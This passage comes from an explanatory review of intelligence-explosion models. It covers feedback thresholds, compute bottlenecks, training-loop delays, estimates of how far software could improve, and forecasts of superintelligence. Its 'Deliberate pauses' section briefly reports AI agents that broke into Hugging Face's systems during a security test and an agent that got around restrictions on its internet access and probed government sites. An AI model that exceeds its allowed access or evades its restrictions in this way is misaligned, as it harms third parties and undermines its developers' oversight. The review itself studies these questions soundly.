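After that, their speed doubles every month, or 4,096-fold each year. By the end of the fifth year they are about 260,000 times as fast as the originals. A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite speed but not an enormous and very sudden change. How long the real loops take, and how far the process could go before it ran out of improvements, are separate questions.

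Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion could well follow this pattern. Progress would speed up while AI was shortening the loop, then settle into fast exponential growth once the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off. He also warns that AI research could become dangerous even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster, the world would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

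*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, which uses a reproduction number like the one for an infectious disease. If the number is above 1, a small improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. A laboratory can speed up the process by adding compute or researchers, but an early advantage can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. For example, with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the advantage could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year.

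Burtsev also shows that an industry can cross the threshold even if none of its laboratories has done so alone, because an improvement at one laboratory can help another, whose work later helps the first. Measurements inside a single laboratory could miss this.

### How close is current AI to the threshold?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to answer this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and compute stay the same. This is a stricter test than whether AI speeds up research at all. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before could be correct even if the speed-up is not self-sustaining.

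Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In Epoch's data, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, 4.5 points roughly double research productivity. They assume that r is about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. Doubling research productivity is then just enough to make the next doubling of efficiency as fast as the last. Progress would accelerate if each point raised research productivity by more than 15%, and slow down if it raised it by less.

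To estimate the actual figure, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

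Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value for this period may be well below 9%. But they think the value of each point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. So an average over 16 points could be below the threshold even if the latest points were above it.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency grows threefold a year, but they also cite a more recent estimate of tenfold. Using that figure would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold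 in six months. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which numbers the laboratories would need to publish.

Even if AI did cross the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting short burst of progress a growth spurt. Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms. If AI can speed up only the parts of a program that take nine-tenths of its running time, the program can become at most ten times faster.

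Cunningham and colleagues also think that an acceleration is more likely to begin in a narrow set of abilities than in all of them. AI might improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, and much more slowly at everything else. That progress could spread to other areas, for example if AI discovered a way to learn from much less data. Until that happened, AI's abilities would be extremely uneven.

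### Why measurements cannot settle it

Better data would help, but Ord argues that no measurements taken over a limited period can prove that an explosion is coming or rule one out. Whether growth is singular depends on how the AI improves at every level of capability from now on. A laboratory might find that m is 1.2 today and then see it fall below 1 after a few more doublings, or find that m is 0.9 and then make a discovery that pushes it above 1. Ord therefore considers a measured value above 1 to be only limited evidence for an explosion.

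Rising growth rates also do not prove that an AI's capability will become infinite at a finite date. They always lead to that result under the equation dA/dt = kA^m if they keep rising, but the equation is only one possible rule for growth. Suppose that an AI's capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the monthly growth rate continued to rise by ten percentage points each month, growth would keep accelerating, but capability would be finite on every future date.

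If capability A grows at the rate A × log(A), it never becomes infinite, but at the slightly faster rate A × log(A)^1.01 it becomes infinite in a finite time. Measurements of AI capability are far too rough to detect such a small difference, so if the true rate were near the borderline, researchers could not tell which side it was on.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Thorstad argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in performance, and one of his examples is the Elo rating, a measure of playing strength in chess and Go. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A steady rise in a program's Elo rating means that its odds of beating a fixed opponent are growing exponentially. Neither the linear nor the exponential description is obviously the right one. Thorstad's other examples,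 which include weather prediction and protein folding, don't depend on Elo, but anyone who claims that intelligence itself grows linearly or exponentially still needs a reason to prefer one scale.

Singular growth does not depend on this choice, because if a quantity reaches infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But some measures can reach infinity without anything very dramatic happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, although its accuracy has only risen to 100%. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, behaves similarly. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test, but it might still be worse than a person at learning something new.

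Burtsev adds that the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether self-improvement is amplifying itself. A laboratory with enough money and researchers can improve its models quickly without self-amplification, and a process that has just become self-amplifying may be too slow at first for anyone to notice. He recommends measuring the parts of the loop separately over several development cycles, including how much each improvement helps with the next and how quickly the research gets harder. Ord suggests governments could require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

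## How much do compute and time slow it down?

Researchers can rarely tell by thinking alone whether a new training method will work. They have to train models with and without it and compare the results, which takes chips and time. The simplest form of the growth equation leaves this out and assumes that more AI researchers, or better ones, always bring faster progress.

AI could soon make research labor plentiful. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands. If a company went from 2,000 human researchers to two million AI researchers without adding chips for experiments, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for testing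 ideas.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and programming and 10 spent waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the thinking and programming 1,000 times faster, those 90 days shrink to about two hours. But the experiments still take 10 days, so the whole cycle is only about 9.9 times faster.

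If experiments take 10 days of a 100-day research cycle, making the thinking a million times faster would speed up the whole cycle by a factor of just under 10. Also cutting the experiments to 5 days would raise that to almost 20. A company with plenty of AI researchers would therefore have good reason to assign them to shortening experiments, though Amdahl's law doesn't predict whether they would succeed. The possible speedup also depends heavily on the share of time that experiments take up today. If they took half of the cycle, infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace.

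### Can thinking replace compute?

Amdahl's law treats thinking and experiments as separate steps, so more of one can never make up for too little of the other. Economists allow for more cases. They call two inputs substitutes if a lot of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as gas heating can for electric heating, and complements if extra units of one are little use without more of the other, as with bicycle frames and wheels.

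The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a pair of inputs falls on this range. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula to combine research compute K and intellectual labour L into a single amount of research effort F:

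F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number γ is the weight given to compute. The table shows what happens if γ is 0.1, both inputs start at 1, and labour then grows while compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times as much labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 9.9 times as much | 10 times as much |
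| 1 | About 500 times as much | No limit |
| 2.58 | About 840 times as much | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, the formula turns into Amdahl's law, which is why 9.9 appears again.

Whitfill and Wu apply this to self-improvement with fixed compute. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to be greater than β, as it did when compute was left out. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion requires β to be negative. Ideas would then have to get easier to find as AI improved, and a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so they think a software-only explosion depends largely on σ.

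The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. How strongly they responded to the change in relative price should indicate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other.

The answer depends on how one measures compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted the amount of calculation, they got a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. On this estimate, a large enough AI workforce could make up for a shortage of chips.

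They then counted how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments had become more expensive even though compute had become cheaper. For example, if the price of compute falls tenfold but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times more. By this measure, the price of experiments rose faster than researchers' pay, yet the laboratories still moved their spending towards experiments, as if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinkers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

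Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which about 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two estimates may not measure the same thing. A fixed ratio also implies that the number of full-size experiments a laboratory could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

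The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell to 0.89, which is just within the range for complements. Both also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive.

Better data would help, but the two estimates also reflect a disagreement about whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. If they do, raw compute is the right measure, and clever researchers can do a lot with it. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, the number of full-size experiments matters more.

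### How much did past progress depend on scale?

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of this gain. They took a small model, removed or replaced its modern features, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total below a hundredfold.

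Most of the missing progress seems to appear only in large models. The biggest improvement was the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, on which today's language models are based. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that at the scale of 2023, the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better way of dividing compute between larger models and more training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Measured in orders of magnitude, these two changes make up 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

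The exact figures are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, or weights, so reaching 2023 takes a long extrapolation, which is sensitive to small errors in how fast the LSTM improves with scale. The reconstructed total is about 3,400, not 22,000. The study also stops before the recent advances in training models to reason. Still, the general finding has persuaded other researchers, including Cunningham and colleagues, who accept that progress in algorithms has so far favoured large scales.

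This makes past software progress a doubtful guide to a future in which compute stops growing. Suppose a laboratory trains the same Transformer design every year, with more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its models would seem to get about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Some of what looks like software progress may therefore come from using more compute.

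Chan and colleagues conclude that existing estimates of r, the returns to software research, may be too high if compute is fixed. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2, and lowering it by only a sixth would bring it to the threshold of 1.

The AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, among others, doubt that AI could improve very far through software alone. They expect a software-only burst to make software about ten times as efficient before it ends. If software normally becomes three times as efficient each year, that gain equals about two years of ordinary progress. Making two years of software progress in a few months could be very disruptive, but it would be a small step towards anything godlike.

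### Ways around a shortage of compute

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) accept that limited compute would slow AI research, but they think there are plausible ways around the problem and that progress could keep accelerating. In the past, better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need, so the same chips could run more and more of them. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every six months.

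Whether this helps depends on what the laboratory does with the compute it saves. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can repeat last year's experiments with half the compute. But if it uses the better software to train a more capable model on all its chips, a full-size experiment on that model takes as much compute as full-size experiments did before. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't increase the number of full-size experiments, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and final training runs by the same proportion. Eth and Davidson's argument is much stronger if smaller experiments remain informative.

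Researchers already use scaling laws to predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. However, in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind raises the ceiling on research effort without removing it, so it does not affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

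The history of the Transformer offers some support to both sides. Small experiments would have shown that it was better than the LSTM, so a lab with few chips could have picked the right design. But they would have greatly understated its advantage. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones, so researchers who ran only small experiments would discard them.

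AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. Davidson made this argument, along with the one about smaller experiments, in an April 2025 reply to the compute objection. The possible gain depends on how many experiments are currently wasted. If one experiment in ten leads to a useful improvement, perfect judgement would make each experiment ten times as productive on average. A more intelligent AI couldn't raise the success rate any further, though it might find ideas that are worth more when they succeed. For now, Claude's judgement about what to try next is mixed. In Anthropic's test, its suggestions were usually better than the researchers' choices when the researchers had taken a wrong turn, but usually worse when they had chosen well.

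Some improvements hardly need experiments. A faster way to multiply matrices, like the one AlphaEvolve found, gives the same answers as the old way, so researchers can check it without training a large model. Chan and colleagues suggest that a shortage of compute would push AI researchers towards such work. Some progress would then continue, but it might not include the new designs and training methods that have mattered most.

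Formal models can't settle the question while their authors disagree about what to include. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, mentions that compute for experiments could hold up progress but leaves this out of its model. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, a leading defender of the software explosion, call the evidence on compute mixed.

### How long does each loop take?

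More chips would let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but would not necessarily make any one experiment finish sooner. How long a round of self-improvement takes depends heavily on what the AI is changing.

Self-improvement is fastest when an agent rewrites its own instructions or tools and leaves the model unchanged. It can make such changes in seconds, and Chen and colleagues note that they need no separate training phase. Testing them usually takes longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, averaged about four hours per round.

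Training a new model is much slower. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can take three months or more. Improving hardware generally takes years, because someone has to build chip plants, data centres and power supplies.

A three-month wait would make a large difference to a fast explosion. Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after full automation if only the rising difficulty of research slowed AI progress. They use estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 and an initial doubling time of four and a half months for software efficiency. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. The ninth takes about two weeks, and by its end, about 17 months after the start, progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at first.

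Now suppose each doubling requires a new training run, and each run takes at least three months. The first two doublings still take 4.5 and 3.4 months. The third would have taken 2.6 months, but now it and every later doubling take three. Nine doublings take about 29 months, and progress never exceeds one and a half times its starting speed. This is a simple case of the minimum generation time that Ord describes.

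Assuming only one doubling per run may be too pessimistic. While one model is training, the existing AI researchers could find several more improvements and put them all into the next model. Each loop would then bring a larger gain, although the researchers would be no better than the last finished model.

A laboratory could also avoid some of the wait by improving a model it has already trained. Eth and Davidson report that individual techniques, such as better prompting and extra training for particular tasks, have often improved performance in some areas more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally about as much as a hundredfold increase.

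The other way to save time is to shorten the training runs. If efficiency doubles every six months, a model that takes 90 days to train today would take about 11 days on the same chips a year and a half from now, but it would be no better than today's model. A laboratory has to divide each gain in efficiency between training faster and training a better model. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much long training runs would hold back an explosion, and it is unclear how far these workarounds can go.

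### Chips, money and electricity

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and report that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The compute used in individual training runs can't keep growing faster than total capacity forever, because the runs would have to take up a larger share of the world's chips each year or keep getting longer.

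Money is another limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. At that rate, a budget of $100 billion would grow to exceed the annual output of the world economy within eight years. If spending stopped growing, their estimates for chips and algorithms imply that effective compute would still rise about 4.5-fold a year, roughly half the usual multiple. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the gains from algorithms would slow too.

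New data centres also need electricity, land and permission. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, the cancelled projects were worth $85 billion. Genewein and colleagues still think current investment in energy and very large data centres makes it credible that effective compute will grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade.

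AI could help relieve these shortages by designing better chips, running the factories that make them, and earning the money to pay for more. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. The hardware improvements would start slowly, since the first better chips would come from factories people had already built. An explosion that depended on hardware would probably give the rest of the world years of warning, unlike one driven by software alone.

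### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also slow AI down on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

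OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses were voluntary and did not bind other developers. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of pausing particular AI research work in data centres, so that the decision would not rest entirely with competing companies. A pause of a given length would delay more progress as an explosion sped up. When software efficiency takes four and a half months to double, a two-week pause delays little progress. By the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation, it would delay a whole doubling.

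## How far could one burst of self-improvement go?

The size of a burst of self-improvement depends on how many improvements are left to find and whether AI can keep finding them with the chips it has. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a simple model to estimate both the speed and the size of such a burst in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

### Davidson and Houlden's model

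The model starts when a company has an AI that can do all of its AI research. The company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies of the AI that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The company gets no more chips, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal. Davidson and Houlden measure the result in years of progress at the recent pace. One such year is roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute, and they assume half of it comes from software.

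Three estimates largely determine the results:

- **The initial speed-up.** Full automation makes software improve 2 to 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to software research, r.** The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the effective limit.** Software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, with a median of 11.

The initial speed-up is far below 900 because the AI researchers share the same chips and duplicate some of each other's work. In one of Davidson and Houlden's calculations, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.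 But the model assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for a shortage of compute. If research depends on full-size experiments as strictly as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, even a speed-up of 8 is much too high.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. They count any improvement as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. An eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to 11.4 days. Each doubling then multiplies the length of the next one by

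2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and its median is 0.3. When r is 1.2, the factor is about 0.97, so the second doubling takes 3% less time than the first. The model also lowers r by the same amount after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit. The limit is 11 years of overall progress away in the median case. Software supplies half of overall progress and doubles four times a year, so those 11 years equal 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings.

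| Doubling | r at its start | Length | Time from the start to its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 11 days |
| 2nd | 1.19 | 11.0 days | 22 days |
| 3rd | 1.17 | 10.7 days | 33 days |
| 4th | 1.16 | 10.3 days | 43 days |
| 16th | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 5 months |
| 35th | 0.74 | 15.8 days | Almost a year |

With the median values, progress accelerates for about five months and then slows. The 35 doublings in the first year equal a little over four years of ordinary AI progress. Nearly all of this gain comes from the initial jump in speed. If every doubling had taken 11.4 days, the year would have contained 32 of them, so the acceleration adds only about three. After a year, software is still 53 doublings short of the limit, and each further doubling takes longer than the last.

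Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would fit in more than ten. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, and another three to reach OpenAI's o3. Ten years of progress in one would require both a distant limit and an r that stays high for most of the way there. Thirty years of progress in one would require either about 30 orders of magnitude of room for improvement or a fundamentally new kind of AI.

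They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Some of its assumptions make the burst look smaller than it might be. For instance, it leaves out new chips, which a real company would probably keep buying.

### How far away is the limit?

To estimate the limit, Davidson and Houlden begin with human learning. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, then 30 years of learning, or about 10^9 seconds, takes 10^24 FLOP. They suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP. Humans would then learn 10,000 times as efficiently, leaving AI four orders of magnitude behind. To allow for error, they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

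The figure for the brain is very uncertain. Researchers often estimate it by multiplying the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells, by how often signals cross them and by the FLOP needed to imitate each signal. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith used this method to get a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. AI has six orders of magnitude to catch up if the true figure is at the bottom of his range, and two if it is at the top.

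AI could also learn more efficiently than people do. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways this might happen and guess how much each could add.

| Possible advantage over human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more experience than fits into a human life | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only what is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
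| Freedom from the physical constraints of a brain | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the advantages of the most gifted people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning methods than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low guesses gives about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the high ones gives about 90 trillion, or 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was too high, partly because some of the gains might overlap, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders needed to catch up with humans gives a final range of 6 to 16 orders.

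The first row has the most evidence behind it. Research on language models suggests that efficient training uses about 20 pieces of data for every parameter. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in perhaps 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, or one for every 100,000 synapses. If brains followed the same rule, a smaller network with more data could match a brain's performance using about 30,000 times less training compute, but brains may well follow a different rule.

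Most of the other rows are guesswork. It is hard to see why the limit on gains from better learning methods should be 30 times rather than 3,000 or three million. When critics objected, Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the model's range, and reran the model with six orders of magnitude added to the upper end. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of more than ten years rose by about ten percentage points. The model therefore supports a moderate burst much more strongly than it rules out an enormous one.

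The limit might also matter less than the model assumes, because returns could fall sharply long before software gets near it. This could happen, for example, if further progress required huge experiments that the company lacked the chips to run. Erdil and Barnett in effect predict such a fall when they estimate that a software-only burst would end after a tenfold gain.

### What would a million-fold gain mean?

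In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that for an AI that already matches top humans, a tenfold gain in effective compute could provide three times as many copies, make each one 1.25 times as fast, and move it up the ranking of human professionals by a factor of 20. Going from the thousandth-best software engineer to the hundredth-best is a tenfold rise in rank. For an AI that is already the best, another tenfold rise in rank is like choosing the best engineer from ten Earths instead of one.

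A million-fold gain is six of these steps. It gives nearly 1,000 times as many copies, each about four times as fast and almost eight orders of magnitude higher in rank. Davidson and Houlden apply this to a company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and 30 times as fast. The company ends up with 30 million AI researchers at 120 times human speed. If the median expert at a leading AI company ranks about thousandth in the world, the top human is three orders of magnitude higher in rank. Each AI would be ahead of the top human by almost three times that gap.

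Such a workforce might well beat Genewein and colleagues' large group of experts and so qualify as superintelligent. At 120 times human speed, it would do the group's ten years of thinking in one month. However, the AIs would have to be as strong in other fields as in AI research, and any experiments would still take their usual time.

Greenblatt suspects that the ranking method underestimates progress beyond the human range. He prefers standard deviations, which measure how far someone is from the average. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5 and scored about one standard deviation higher on exams designed for people. Greenblatt therefore guesses that each tenfold gain adds about 1.2 standard deviations. An AI that started slightly below the best humans and made a million-fold gain would finish about six standard deviations above them.

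In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. The AI would be slightly further ahead of that person than that person is ahead of an average colleague. Greenblatt thinks this level of ability is probably well beyond what human biology could produce, though perhaps not by a huge margin in quality. He also warns that in some fields, extra ability might stop being very useful just beyond the human range. On this estimate, a million-fold gain would produce an extraordinary workforce, but its individual members would still be recognisably on the human scale.

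A million-fold gain equals about six years of recent progress. Greenblatt's median guess is that AI would make that much progress in the first year after full automation. The median run of Davidson and Houlden's model produces a gain of about 25,000-fold.

### Forecasts of superintelligence

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a much faster path. In it, AI reaches superhuman coding, then superhuman AI research, then superintelligence, all within months of each other in 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, divides the path into similar steps and defines each one.

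| Step | Definition in the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replaces a company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Fully automates AI research and chooses research directions as well as the best human |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-expert-level AI | At least matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
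| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

This standard for superintelligence compares the AI with individuals, whereas Genewein and colleagues compare it with large groups. A lead of two gaps over the best person in every field would be immense, but an AI with that lead could still lack a great deal of knowledge.

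Davidson and Houlden calculate that, in the median forecast behind *AI 2027*, going from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher takes eight months, and reaching superintelligence in every field takes another five. They convert this to about ten years of progress in 13 months. Their own model gives roughly a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than that.

The later model delayed the starting point by several years. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave mid-2032 as his median date for an automated coder. The date moved mainly because he and his colleagues now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Once an automated coder exists, Lifland sees a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year and 60% within three years. In some runs of the model, self-improvement stalls, and reaching superintelligence requires more compute.

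### Better chips and more of them

If software stopped improving, AI could still advance by designing better chips and building more factories. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much improvement each of these feedback loops could still produce.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 12 orders of magnitude |
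| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 6 |
| Chip production on Earth | Years to build new factories | About 5 |

The software figure is based on the assumption that AI starts five orders of magnitude below human learning efficiency and could finish seven above it. Only about two of the six orders for chip technology are possible with the current type of chip. The Sun's output is about two billion times what reaches the Earth, so capturing all of it would allow chip production to grow by another nine orders, for a total of 32.

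Davidson and colleagues think progress is much more likely to accelerate if AI takes over work on hardware as well as software. They put the chance at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology added, and 90% when robots also build the factories. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, so this last feedback loop is slowed less by ideas becoming harder to find.

They think it fairly plausible that software will improve in a fast burst, then slow down after a thousandfold gain. Further progress would then depend on chips and factories and would be gradual at first. In that case, they expect significantly superhuman AI to arrive only after long delays and a lot of industrial growth.

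### Physical limits on computation

The estimate for chip technology depends on a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough power to erase 7 × 10^21 bits per second at Landauer's limit. That is seven million times the 10^15 FLOP per second usually estimated for the brain. The true margin is smaller, because an ordinary chip erases many bits for each FLOP. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go beyond the limit.

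Other bounds are much higher. In 1962 Hans Bremermann argued from quantum mechanics that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10^50 bits per second. In 2000 Seth Lloyd calculated a similar maximum of about 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer. This is more than 10^35 times the estimate for a brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms. But nobody knows how to build anything like Lloyd's computer, which would have to convert its entire mass into energy and run at hundreds of millions of degrees.

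Physics therefore rules out infinite computation but permits vastly more than any brain or chip performs today. These bounds are a poor guide to where self-improvement would stop, because they limit how much a computer can compute, whether it is doing useful research or just counting.

### Lower ceilings

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could end an intelligence explosion:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could lose a game that heavily favoured its opponent.
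- **Resources.** The solar system has only one star, and expanding to others would be slow.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than another kind of program using the same compute.
- **Training data.** The available data may lack the information an AI needs to learn some skills, especially skills that people find hard to put into words.
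- **The starting AI.** Limitations in the first system may halt the process before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

Any of the other ceilings could stop an explosion much earlier than the first one would. Ord observes that people often assume an explosion would continue until it reached the first, and so they imagine its product as omniscient or perfectly rational. A very capable AI might find a way past some of the others, for instance by inventing a new type of computer, but it would have to be good at the right kind of invention and would still need the factories to build that computer.

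A process that makes one improvement after another can also get stuck with a poor design. Davidson and Houlden show that evolution doesn't always find the best solution with the example of a nerve in giraffes that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. An AI could plan further ahead than evolution does, but it might still spend all its effort perfecting neural networks when something quite different would work better. Ord adds that a system might become so large or complex that it could no longer improve itself, even though better designs were possible.

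Even unlimited effective compute might not make an AI good at everything. Ord points out that current methods might plateau in fields with no clear way to rate an answer, however much compute an AI had. An explosion could therefore end with a system far beyond human ability in mathematics and programming but below it in some other kinds of work. An explosion that started from a different AI might end at a very different level.

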